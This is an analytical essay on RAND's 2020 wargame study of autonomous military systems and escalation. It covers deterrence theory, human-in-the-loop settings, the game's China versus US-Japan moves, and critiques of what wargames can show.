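# RAND's 2020 wargame on autonomous systems and escalation: Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines

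## The study and the ideas it rests on

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* is a study of what may happen between hostile states when machines make some of their military decisions. Wong, Yurchak, Button and six colleagues (2020) wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research institute that helped to shape US nuclear strategy during the Cold War. RAND published the 122-page study at the end of February 2020. Its best-known part is a wargame, a staged conflict in which people play the two sides and face the results of their moves. The game set China against the United States and its allies in East Asia, and the conflict escalated in ways the players had not expected.

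Lead author Yuna Huh Wong is a professional wargame designer. In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, a RAND interview from May 2020, Wong gave the question behind the game: "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" Machine speed is a pace of decision too fast for a person to review each step. Autonomous systems operate at that pace. They are machines or programs that, once activated, choose and carry out actions without further human instruction. The term includes drones that hunt for targets, but it also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as software that fends off cyberattacks.

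In its summary of the study, RAND says deterrence has so far meant humans trying to dissuade other humans, and asks what happens to it when the thinking on either side is no longer purely human. RAND calls the work exploratory, "an initial examination", and limits it to conventional crises and conflicts, meaning those without nuclear weapons.

The second limit concerns nuclear weapons, which both China and the United States have. *Deterrence* (2025), a primer from the think tank Defense Priorities, makes the familiar argument that nuclear arsenals leave leaders wary of any step that might end in nuclear war, including conventional fighting. The study's declared scope does not cover how strongly that wariness would restrain a conflict conducted partly by machines.

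### Deterrence and its requirements

Deterrence is persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of some action outweigh its benefits. This standard definition comes from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke, and *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) quotes it. The two main ways to deter are punishment and denial. A state that fears a landing on one of its islands can threaten to bomb the attacker's ports afterwards (punishment), or it can line the beaches with missiles so that the landing looks likely to fail (denial).

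In *Dangerous Thresholds*, an earlier RAND study of escalation, Morgan and colleagues (2008) consider the threat of punishment less reliable on its own. An attacker who cares more about the island than the defender does may accept the bombing or doubt that it will come. Morgan and colleagues would therefore back the threat with visible means of denial.

Junichi Fukuda, who discussed the RAND study for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, writes that deterrence requires a rational opponent, sufficient capability and credible signalling of intentions.

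Rationality here only requires the opponent to weigh costs against gains, not to weigh them as anyone else would. One government may fear most for its own survival, another for its economy or its standing abroad, and a threat aimed at the wrong one will fail to deter. What counts as sufficient capability also depends on what the particular opponent fears. Fukuda concludes that the more closely a state tailors its deterrence to one adversary, the more it relies on understanding that adversary correctly.

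Signalling means using words or actions to show another state what one intends or is prepared to do. A signal has to convey will as well as capability, because an opponent who sees the missiles but doubts that anyone would fire them has no reason to stop. It also has to reassure, because an adversary who expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. Defense Priorities points out that deterrence implies a promise not to harm an adversary who does hold back.

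Military signals can be misread in ordinary situations. Suppose a government sends two destroyers to an ally's coast for a live-fire exercise, to show that it would defend the ally. To a rival across the water, the loaded launchers and the crews at their stations look much as they would just before an attack.

A state can also send a signal it did not intend, even when no machines are making decisions. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the weapon suited the job. Morgan and colleagues recount that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

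### Protecting allies, and holding steady in a crisis

Direct deterrence protects a state's own territory, while extended deterrence protects an ally's. For example, the United States promises to fight for Japan and hopes that the promise alone will keep an attacker away. Both the opponent and the ally have to believe this promise. An opponent that doubts it may attack, and an ally that doubts it may come to terms with the opponent or arm itself, even though nobody has attacked yet.

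An aggressor hardly needs persuading that a state will defend itself, but is harder to convince that it will fight for an ally. NSI's *Extended Deterrence* (2019), a briefing from an American research firm, notes that reasonable confidence in the threat may be enough to deter an aggressor in a two-party contest, and that extended deterrence arguably carries a much higher burden.

States have tried to meet that burden by making their promises hard to break. Sacks describes two methods, which the political scientist James Fearon named tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they stake their political credibility on responding to an attack. They sink costs when they commit resources in advance, usually by stationing forces abroad. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin to deter a Soviet invasion. Glenn Snyder, another deterrence theorist, compared such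 troops to a plate-glass window that an invader has to smash to get in, which guarantees that the protector will respond.

Much of that image's force comes from the soldiers being people whose deaths a government could not ignore. An important question for the RAND study is therefore whether an unmanned ship or aircraft can have the same effect.

Crisis stability is the degree to which opponents in a confrontation can avoid war without feeling pressed to strike first, once deterrence is already under strain. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, one of the wargame report's nine authors, follows Forrest Morgan in stressing that it depends on how states build and position their forces. A weapon that seriously threatens the other side but is easy to destroy makes a crisis less stable. The other side gains by hitting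 it early, and the owner gains by using it before that happens, so both can feel pressure to strike first even if neither wants a war.

Laird also borrows Alexander George's warning that a force that is very good at speed and surprise can leave no room for the pauses political leaders need to send a message or wait for a reply. Commanders want speed and surprise because they win battles.

### Escalation that nobody chose

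Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side cares about. Strategists used to picture it as a ladder, and Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs. Morgan and colleagues object that states can slip into wider wars unintentionally, which is hard to picture as climbing a ladder. They prefer the image of picking one's way down a treacherous ravine. Escalation is deliberate when a government decides that a bigger fight will serve it better or wants to frighten its opponent. The other two kinds are unintended, and people often confuse them.

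Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. For example, country A's admirals might consider it routine to send patrol aircraft to search a stretch of international water for submarines. But if country B hides its nuclear missile submarines there, it might see the search as the first step towards sinking them and shoot down one of the aircraft.

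Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody intended. For example, one aircraft on the same patrol might wander over B's coast because its navigation fails, and B's air defences might destroy it. The outcome is the same as in the first case, but the cause is different because nobody in A ordered a flight over B.

The Korean War shows how one side can cross another's threshold for escalation without realising it. In late 1950, United Nations forces under American leadership drove north through Korea. Their governments had considered whether the advance might bring China into the war, and had dismissed the idea. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the point. The Chinese army entered the war, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long placed China's threshold at the Yalu River, on its own border, but later work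 in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, much further south. Scholars needed decades and access to those records to identify the line, so a general in the field had little chance of doing so.

The standard example of accidental escalation dates from 24 August 1940, when a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

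Inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies, and threats do little to prevent either, because a state cannot be deterred from escalating when it does not know it is doing so. Information about where each side's thresholds lie helps prevent inadvertent escalation, but governments hesitate to give it because naming a threshold can mean admitting a weakness. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, good training and clear rules of engagement. Morgan and colleagues add that the remedies can work against one another, since preparations meant to deter a deliberate attack may make an accident more likely.

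These definitions assume a person who either meant the act or did not, which makes them somewhat harder to apply to autonomous systems. Suppose a commander activates a drone and it later fires on a ship. The commander intended the drone to operate, but never considered that particular shot. The most workable test is whether the drone did what its makers and commanders had set it to do. If it did, and the other side took this as a grave step, the escalation was inadvertent. If a fault or a misidentified target produced the shot, the escalation was accidental. When operators cannot fully predict a system's behaviour, it may be hard to tell which kind of escalation occurred, even afterwards.

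MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few wars in history began without policymakers' authorization. The two cases above are consistent with that argument. Mao's government authorized its intervention in Korea, and Churchill's government authorized the raid on Berlin, though each decision followed an unintended step.

### The person and the loop

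People can often set how much a machine decides for itself. A warship's missile defence system, for example, can have three modes for dealing with an incoming enemy missile. In the first, the system detects and tracks the missile and works out an interception, then waits for an officer to approve the shot. The officer is "in the loop". In the second, the system fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it, so the officer is "on the loop". In the third, the system fires under rules that someone programmed beforehand and no person takes part, so everyone aboard is "out of the loop".

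Real ships with the US Navy's Aegis combat system have such a switch. Crews can use it to turn on Auto-Special, a mode in which the system automatically shoots down incoming warheads under carefully programmed rules, according to Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020). Fukuda notes that such missile defences can also run with a person on the loop, and considers the risk of escalation relatively low then.

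The automatic setting is attractive because a missile may leave too little time for anyone to think. But the same lack of time weakens the supervised setting. An officer who has two or three seconds to veto a shot is nominally on the loop but in practice nearly out of it. Even a slow system can reduce the human role. If the machine cannot explain its advice in terms a person can follow, the person in the loop can do little except go along with it, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article.

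The ship looks the same from outside in all three modes, so an opponent has to guess whether a person or a machine will decide to fire.

### What one wargame can establish

RAND has debated how to learn from games for most of its existence. In the 1950s, two of its divisions each built a political-military wargame. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of that work, one division hoped to make international politics predictable through quantitative methods, while the other saw it as more like an art and used games to observe intuition and judgment. The game in the 2020 study is closer to the second approach.

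It was an exploratory wargame, which a team plays once or a few times to bring out problems and ideas, without a controlled comparison. Expert players face a loosely scripted situation and may try almost anything plausible, and referees decide the results. A live opponent will do some things that the players have not thought of. Wong defends the method by citing Thomas Schelling, the Nobel-winning economist and RAND wargamer, who remarked that people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, however intelligent they are.

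If a wargame escalates, it shows that at least one group of informed people could get from that starting point to that outcome, and planners can ask whether the same could happen in reality. It doesn't show how likely that is, because another group might have played differently. The cause of the escalation is also uncertain. In RAND's interview, Wong says that everyone in the scenario had autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, so the game had no version without them to show whether the players would have escalated anyway.

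An experimental wargame supplies that missing version. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes how this was done at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The designers start with a hypothesis that could turn out false. They choose one factor to vary and one outcome to measure, then have many groups play under each condition and test statistically whether the outcome differs between conditions. They need more games to detect a smaller effect.

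The researchers' own game, SIGNAL, put three players in charge of three countries and recorded every move, trade and message. The researchers could then tell whether a game had "gone nuclear" and how early. Others have since applied the approach to artificial intelligence. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games run in early 2023 as a randomized trial, which varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

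Such a design can show whether a factor made escalation more or less common, and by how much, among those players and under those rules. To collect enough games, the Sandia team put SIGNAL online, where thousands of people could reach it, and recruited many players from outside the profession. They also removed referees, so they had to decide in advance what players could do. Players could bargain and deceive one another in the chat window, but they could make only the military moves that the designers had already thought of.

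## The wargame move by move

The game was set in a future where China had become the dominant power in East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation condenses twenty pages of the study into seven bullet points. South Korea makes no move in his version, which describes a conflict between China and a US-Japanese coalition. China left many decisions to AI but used mostly crewed systems, while the coalition kept humans in charge of decisions and used mostly uncrewed systems.

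Fukuda doesn't give the number of players or turns. He also doesn't say how the organisers formed the teams, who judged the outcome of each move or how the game represented AI. RAND's summary of the study and Wong's interview with RAND leave out the same details.

How the game represented AI matters a good deal, because people around a table cannot play at machine speed. Somebody has to decide what advice the Chinese AI gives and whether a drone fires before its commander can stop it. If the designers wrote the advice beforehand, the Chinese team was partly following a script. If the Chinese players made it up, its strangeness came from them. If a referee ruled that machines had fired before anyone could react, that result reflected what the designers already believed about machine speed.

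### From a cyberattack to a missile attack

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with the first attack of the game, a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that helped Chinese commanders make decisions. The attack had little effect because China had done little to modernise its carriers, and a crew that rarely relies on such a system can manage without it. Fukuda reports no deaths from the attack and no direct response to it.

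Japan and the United States then held large joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan administers and China claims. They wanted to show that they could defend themselves there. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched and did nothing.

The Chinese AI next tried to blockade Japan by directing a single destroyer to close a single port. A blockade normally works by cutting a country off from trade, but Japan has plenty of other harbours. The move bewildered the Americans, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. Fukuda gives no reason for the move, which may have been a test of the coalition's reaction or a deliberately mild warning.

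China now took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, a term that usually means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and it sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The coalition sent forces, including uncrewed autonomous aircraft, to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of these aircraft.

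The fighting had destroyed only machines until Japan and the United States finally decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine, killing its crew. Wong told RAND that the team had speculated about a world in which only robots destroyed each other and nobody cared or even noticed, but that "it was a different game" after the sailors died.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets' missile defences responded, but the attack still caused some damage and casualties. The coalition pulled its ships out of range and China declared victory. The game stopped there, but the withdrawal may have been only a pause, because the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had gone on.

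### RAND's findings from the game

One of RAND's four findings from these moves is that manned systems may be better for deterrence than unmanned ones. The best evidence is that China had sunk an unmanned ship and shot down unmanned aircraft before it lost the submarine. Fukuda thinks the low psychological threshold for attacking such targets helped the conflict grow. A crew on the cargo ship might have made the Chinese players hesitate.

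In later moves, however, having people aboard did not prevent attacks. The coalition sank the Chinese submarine despite its crew, and China fired missiles at the coalition's manned ships. At most, the prospect of killing people held China back for a while. The game never put a manned cargo ship in the same position, so it doesn't show how the Chinese team would have treated one.

RAND also found that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. No single move tests this. The nearest evidence is that the coalition held together: Japan exercised, hunted submarines and came under missile fire alongside the United States, although machines made up most of their forces. The finding presumably rests on what the players said to one another, but neither Fukuda nor RAND's summary identifies who played Japan. A Japanese official might feel quite differently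 about an unmanned American squadron than an American analyst playing Japan would.

These two findings can both be true if unmanned forces reassure Japan but do less to deter China. The allies could then enter a crisis feeling safer than they are.

The coalition's choice of autonomy settings at the Senkakus is a much clearer match for RAND's finding that players used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. The logic resembles Fearon's tying of hands, because an officer who switches a ship to automatic gives up some of the freedom to hold fire that comes with approving each shot.

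People are not very good at binding themselves in this way. A participant in US government crisis games of the early 1960s described one attempt to the broadcaster WGBH. American, British, French and German players tested a procedure that divided a crisis into stages, with decisions agreed in advance for each stage. After two and a half days everyone concluded that its main effect was to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. A missile defence system on automatic acts without such an argument, so the commitment is firmer.

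But a commitment deters only if the opponent knows about it. China could not see the setting from outside, and Fukuda does not say whether the coalition announced it. China's calm reaction could mean that it took the warning seriously, that it never noticed the setting, or that the setting didn't worry it because missile defences threaten only those who fire missiles. The finding is a sound record of what the players tried, but it doesn't establish that China received the signal.

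### Where speed acted

The remaining finding is closest to Wong's original question about machine speed. RAND uses "may" in its findings about manned and unmanned systems, but says outright that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame".

Machine speed caused the escalation only if at least one step happened too fast for a person to review and people with more time would probably have chosen differently. CSIS notes that several writers expect military AI to bring "flash wars", in which machines would respond to each other before anyone could step in. Fukuda's list of moves contains no clear example of this.

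The blockade of one port developed slowly, because a destroyer takes hours or days to reach its station and then waits. The Americans had time to study the move and still could not see its purpose. The submarine campaign was also slow, and it followed a change of policy after the blockade failed. The coalition sank the submarine after it had "finally decided" to put up with no more, a phrase that suggests people had run out of patience. China's missile attack was retaliation for the deaths of the crew. Missile defences probably did work at machine speed during that attack, but their purpose was to limit the damage.

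That leaves the cargo ship and the patrol aircraft. Air defences can identify a drone and fire on it within seconds. If Chinese systems did so before any officer had looked at the target, speed played a part, but Fukuda does not say who or what gave the order. Even then, a slower decision might have had the same result. He suggests that China may have seen these attacks as low-risk because they would kill nobody, and an officer who took that view would have approved the shot even after an hour's thought.

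If Fukuda has read the Chinese side correctly, both attacks fit the definition of inadvertent escalation, because China acted deliberately and expected little reaction, but the coalition found the attacks intolerable. The evidence that speed caused the escalation is weak. The fact that the targets were empty explains it at least as well.

Fukuda names two factors behind the escalation: nobody could see the principles the machines acted on, and attacking an unmanned target felt like a small step. He also believes that decisions at machine speed are more prone to unforeseen events because people have no chance to intervene, and he places China's forces in that category. But he doesn't identify a moment in the game when someone would have intervened and couldn't.

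RAND's description of the whole study fits the moves better. In it, RAND attributes inadvertent escalation to machine decision-making in general and gives speed as one of several reasons. Another is that machine decisions differ from human understanding, which the blockade illustrates well. RAND also cites many countries' willingness to use autonomous systems and their lack of experience with them.

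Wong told RAND that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The American side plainly did not expect its opponent to blockade one harbour, but the claim that humans couldn't manage the escalation is harder to match to the moves. People on the coalition side considered their position before they sank the submarine, and they later chose to withdraw. They may have managed the conflict badly, but they were still making the large decisions. However, Wong saw the game, and Fukuda's summary of it is only a page long. One of his bullet points, most likely the one about the aircraft, could have left out a fast exchange between machines.

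Speed can also keep a confrontation small. The participant who spoke to WGBH recalled that promptness often mattered more than numbers in the games about Berlin. A platoon was enough if it was available within 24 hours, but after that the players needed a company, and later more. A quick response from unmanned forces could have the same benefit if the other side understood it.

A second game with slower machines would have helped to isolate the effect of speed, but few organisers have the resources to run both. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, says that wargames are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and that the players, the referees and the structure of the game can all affect the result. The same article says that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how the players reach their decisions. A record of what the Chinese team said just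 before it shot down the aircraft would be better evidence for the finding about speed than the shootdown itself.

### Whether a game can teach anything about deterrence

Timothy Heath, a senior researcher at RAND, raises a broader objection. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023), he warns analysts against using combat games to study deterrence and escalation. He was writing about the many recent games on a war over Taiwan, which he accepts are useful for military questions. In one that CSIS ran 22 times, the United States lost 200 aircraft, 20 warships and two aircraft carriers. Planners can learn from this how vulnerable surface ships are and how many munitions they need to store.

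Heath argues that a military decision, such as how to deploy a squadron, depends almost entirely on facts about armed forces, which game designers have. But a decision to start, widen or end a war also depends on the economy, domestic politics, allies and anything else the leader is afraid of losing. Participants in the CSIS game, for example, debated whether placing US marines on Taiwan before a war would be "too provocative", a question that data about ships and missiles cannot settle.

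Wargame designers usually copy the present world and add a crisis to start the war. Heath thinks this builds a contradiction into the game. China and the United States have stayed at peace partly because they have strong reasons to, and a sudden crisis over Taiwan does not remove those reasons, so participants find the war hard to believe. He would model scenarios on past wars between great powers, which typically had several causes and drew in many countries. He thinks a US-Chinese war would probably follow a long period of bitter hostility and repeated military crises.

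Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2020 game. Its designers set out to study escalation rather than adapting a combat game to a political question. They also imagined a changed region, with a dominant China and a coalition against it, which is closer to what Heath recommends than a copy of the present.

But Fukuda says little about motives in his retelling. China wants to impose its will on the region, but he reports no specific demand that Japan could have accepted or refused. He doesn't mention how a submarine campaign would affect China's own trade or how the Japanese public reacted to losing the ship. The choice to sink the submarine was a political decision of the kind Heath describes. A real prime minister or president would have had much more to weigh, and might have continued to tolerate the loss of drones.

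Schelling's remark that people cannot list what has not occurred to them amounts to a reply to Heath's article, although Wong cited it more than two years before the article appeared. Schelling made the remark in a 1987 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). He praised games for making minds work faster and for letting people try policies they were not yet ready to propose. But he granted that ordinary analysis could in principle yield the same insights. Analysis cannot, however, supply the surprises that come from playing against an opponent with different ideas.

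An American analyst listing China's options would probably have included a blockade of Japan but not the game's blockade of one harbour by one ship. Having seen that move in the game, planners can prepare for an opponent whose moves make no sense to them and may come from a machine. This preparation is useful even if no Chinese AI ever recommends this particular blockade.

Schelling's argument justifies using a game to find possibilities, but not to draw conclusions about causes, such as the finding about speed. It also doesn't fully answer Heath's objection, because players may make a surprising move because of something the designers left out. For example, sinking a submarine is easier when no voters or financial markets will react. RAND's staff were already debating the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in 1964, when Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones circulated a series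 of drafts on the subject, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant.

Players do not always become reckless when their decisions have no real consequences, though. In the early-1960s games described to WGBH, the referees gave both teams false information to provoke them into more aggressive action, but this rarely worked. The participant said this was because senior American officials would not behave recklessly even in a game and expected the same caution from the Soviets. Those games rarely came close to the use of nuclear weapons, a much higher threshold than any the RAND players crossed.

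The early players also insisted that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other. They found it easier to imagine the Soviet side sending East German troops against the Americans than Soviet troops. Unmanned ships and aircraft may have played the same role in the RAND game as the East Germans, since they let two great powers start fighting before either had to kill the other's people.

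## The report's theory of machines and deterrence

Deterrence depends on each side understanding the other, and RAND expects machines to add new ways for that understanding to fail. Traditionally, each side's leaders tried to work out what the other side's leaders feared and intended. If each side also has one machine that makes decisions, there are four parties, each with three others to understand, so two directions of understanding become twelve. Junichi Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, sorts the new relationships by who deters whom: people will have to deter machines, machines will have to deter people, and machines will have to deter each other.

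Deterring a machine is different from deterring a general, who may worry about casualties or disgrace. A machine feels no fear and avoids only the outcomes its design or training leads it to avoid, and an opponent has to guess what those are. Sacks points out that even engineers struggle to predict what a neural network will do, because they cannot trace how it reaches a decision.

Machines also have to interpret people, which Fukuda expects to be difficult because deterrent signals are subtle and depend on context. When two destroyers arrive off an ally's coast, an officer watching them may know that their government announced the exercise a month ago, but a targeting system may have only the ships' range, heading and radar emissions.

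When two machines meet, their actions may not reflect any human intention that the other side could interpret. For example, two rival states might have patrol drones over the same stretch of sea. One drone turns towards the other to identify it. The second drone's rules class an approaching aircraft as a threat, so it locks on with its radar, which the first drone's rules class as an attack. Both drones have followed their instructions, but neither commander intended to threaten the other.

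### People and their own machines

People can also misread the machines on their own side. RAND suggests that past cases of autonomous systems mistakenly engaging friendly or civilian targets may help in understanding how more advanced systems will fail. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a similar case from early in the Iraq War of 2003, when US Army crews with Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to give up one's own judgment to a machine, and found it throughout the Patriot force.

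In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, resisted the same pressure. A satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles with its highest level of confidence, while a screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov judged the odds of a real attack to be about even and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues note that the satellite had measured a flash of light. A display that showed only a flash of light would have made automation bias less likely, though the officer would have had to take the extra step of interpreting it. Both cases suggest that having a person in the loop helps little unless that person has reason to doubt the machine and is willing to act on it.

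### Why machines may miss a de-escalation

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence and especially de-escalation. Sacks, citing the study, explains that designers often build autonomous systems to decide quickly and exploit any opening they detect, so the systems may escalate where a person would hesitate to disturb the status quo.

Burgess Laird's June 2020 essay for RAND describes how reducing military operations could go wrong. Suppose countries A and B have fought over an island for a week, and A's government wants to talk but doesn't want to look weak by asking for a ceasefire. Instead, it halves its air patrols and pulls its ships back fifty miles. A human commander on B's side might wonder why the patrols had thinned when A had lost no aircraft, and call the capital. An autonomous system tasked with exploiting every tactical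 opportunity would detect the gaps in A's air cover and attack through them. A's leaders would probably conclude that B had rejected their offer, and would be slower to try restraint again.

Threats depend less than withdrawals on B understanding A's intention. If A sends more ships, B's system may calculate that an attack would now bring heavier losses and hold back, without recognizing the ships as a message. A withdrawal lowers the expected losses, so it works only if B understands the intention behind it. Laird warns that threats can also misfire, since an autonomous system might mistake a show of resolve for preparations for an immediate attack.

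Designers could instruct a system to hold fire whenever the enemy pulls back. But an enemy who learned of the rule could retreat, rearm in safety and return, so commanders would have good reason to resist the rule. People also miss signals, as both sides did in Korea in 1950, and Laird accepts that the task is hard enough when people make every decision. RAND made its prediction in early 2020, before language models could discuss what an enemy's withdrawal might mean. The prediction fits software that controls weapons better than it fits an AI adviser built on such a model.

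### Who decides and who is present

RAND argues that different mixes of people and machines could change how two sides escalate. As Fukuda explains the argument, it matters whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and which of them are mainly present on the battlefield.

Suppose a rival shoots down an aircraft that has strayed over its coast. If the aircraft was a drone and people make the decisions, ministers can spend a day deciding how to protest. Escalation is less likely in this case because people have a chance to stop it, and a miscalculation does less harm because nobody has died. If the aircraft had a crew and machines make the decisions, its automated escorts may already have fired back by the time ministers hear that the crew is dead. Nobody had time to intervene, and the deaths give the government a strong reason to retaliate. Fukuda calls escalation extremely likely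 in these conditions.

This reasoning focuses on what happens after a loss. But an opponent may also be more willing to attack machines, as the Chinese players seem to have been. Sacks adds that a government may be more willing to launch escalatory operations when fewer of its people are at risk. Unmanned forces could therefore lead to more clashes, but less serious ones. They would make a crisis safer only if both sides kept tolerating these clashes.

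In the game, the coalition mostly had people making decisions and machines in the field, while China mostly had machines making decisions and people in the field. Fukuda traces the escalation to this difference. In this account, China's reliance on AI confused the Americans and led to the attacks on unmanned targets. The coalition's response then killed people because the Chinese submarine had a crew, and this pushed China to retaliate. The account explains China's retaliation better than the coalition's response, since the coalition was the first side to kill even though it had people making its decisions and had lost only machines.

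Fukuda also draws what he calls an "unavoidable" lesson from the game, that the coalition's less escalatory posture left it passive while China decided when to escalate. If he is right, the safer mix of people and machines also gives up the initiative, and governments would feel pressure to abandon it. The moves in the game only partly support him. China did choose the blockade, the submarine campaign and the missile attack, but the coalition launched the opening cyberattack and chose to sink the submarine. China's role in the scenario may also explain much of its lead, because a state that sets out to impose its will on a region will often move first, whether people or machines make its decisions.

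It is also uncertain whether China would hand so many decisions to machines. Sacks notes that the Chinese Communist Party prizes central control of its armed forces, which makes it less likely to delegate. But the party also distrusts its officers' ability to make decisions, which makes machines more attractive.

### Software and physical systems, fast and slow

RAND's other classification concerns the machines themselves. Some are software, which the study calls autonomous "at rest", and others have physical bodies and are autonomous "in motion". Either kind may operate at machine speed or slowly enough for people to take part. Fukuda gives examples of all four combinations, including these:

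| | Machine speed | Human pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A program that counters cyberattacks | A command system that combines sensor data and helps an officer decide |
| **Physical system** | A vehicle's defence against anti-tank rockets | A loitering weapon, which searches an area for a target to attack |

Fukuda thinks people will inevitably be out of the loop in cyber defence because waiting for human approval would take too long, even though this raises the risk of escalation. He thinks the command system poses limited risk because a person always makes the decision. The vehicle defence is fast but fires only at incoming rockets. He worries less about defensive systems of this type than about offensive ones, although an air-defence system could still mistake an airliner for an attacker. The loitering weapon is offensive but slow enough for a person to stay in the loop. He expects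 slower physical systems like it to become the most common on future battlefields.

Fukuda generally rates fast systems as riskier than slow ones, and physical systems as apparently riskier than software. He allows exceptions to both, since a cyberattack can cause serious escalation without any physical weapon. The game suggests another exception. China's Laoshi was a decision-support system, the type that should carry limited risk, yet some sort of AI direction led to the baffling blockade of one port.

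### What allies can see

RAND also concludes that autonomous and unmanned systems could affect extended deterrence and US ability to assure allies. Washington could accept the loss of a drone squadron much more easily than the loss of the brigade that guaranteed a response in Berlin, though the wargame's players did not necessarily see unmanned forces as a weaker commitment.

Autonomy might provide a different guarantee, because a machine can respond to an attack regardless of what politicians decide at the time. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by unmanned vessels that will fire on any foreign craft within a set distance. He thinks the blockade is most stable when the vessels reliably do what their owner intends and the opponent knows it. An opponent who doubts their reliability may probe them. He therefore recommends that states test such weapons openly, which means giving up some secrecy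 about how they work.

Even open tests may not be convincing, because the effects of software are hard to demonstrate before a war, as Horowitz and colleagues point out in writing about automated nuclear retaliation. They borrow Herman Kahn's image of a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other no choice but to swerve. A state that automates its response but cannot prove it is like a driver who removes the wheel without the other driver seeing. It has given up the freedom to stop and gained no deterrence in return. An ally faces a similar problem, since it cannot see a ship's settings from outside either.

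### Laird's four mechanisms

Laird applied the theory to a possible crisis between the United States and Russia, and described four ways autonomous weapons could make it worse.

A government that faces weapons able to attack at machine speed may feel pressure to strike first, because it fears losing much of its force before it can respond. That fear can persist after fighting begins, and a state that expects to lose very quickly may escalate, possibly as far as using nuclear weapons.

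Military action may also move faster than political decisions, as Alexander George warned. Laird accepts that acting faster than an enemy can respond has advantages against a state such as Iraq or Serbia. But against a nuclear-armed state, it can rule out a diplomatic solution while leaving the enemy's leaders able to launch nuclear weapons.

A third danger is that conventional attacks may look like attacks on nuclear forces. In Laird's example, set in about 2030 after a Russian invasion in the Baltics, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, to help drive the invaders out. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks. Moscow could take the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. This would be inadvertent escalation,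 and it goes beyond RAND's 2020 study, which was limited to conventional conflicts.

The fourth mechanism is the difficulty of sending and reading signals when autonomous weapons are everywhere, which the example of the thinned patrols illustrates.

The pressure to strike first and the fear of losing nuclear forces can both arise when the machines work properly, and even when they are less capable than the other side believes. Horowitz and colleagues doubt, for example, that drones could find and destroy a country's entire fleet of nuclear missile submarines. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and communicate poorly through water, and an attacker would need to hit every submarine at nearly the same time. But a government that wrongly thought its submarines were exposed might still put its nuclear forces on higher alert or let more junior commanders launch them.

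*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article on nuclear deterrence, tentatively reaches a conclusion similar to Laird's: other things being equal, more automation and less human decision-making will probably raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. The article describes the whole debate as largely speculative because nobody had yet seen how AI would affect deterrence in the real world. Both views therefore rest mainly on argument, with little independent evidence to support them.

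### How autonomy could buy time

Horowitz and colleagues share many of these worries but argue that automation could also give leaders more time. Military sensors produce more data than people can sort through. Software that interpreted it could show leaders that no surprise attack was under way. A rival that knew its preparations would be visible would also have less reason to try one.

Automation can also shorten the steps that follow a decision. Suppose a government learns that missiles may land in fifteen minutes, and it needs nine minutes to send and carry out its orders. Its leaders have six minutes to decide whether the warning is real. If software reduces the nine minutes to three, they have twelve minutes to decide.

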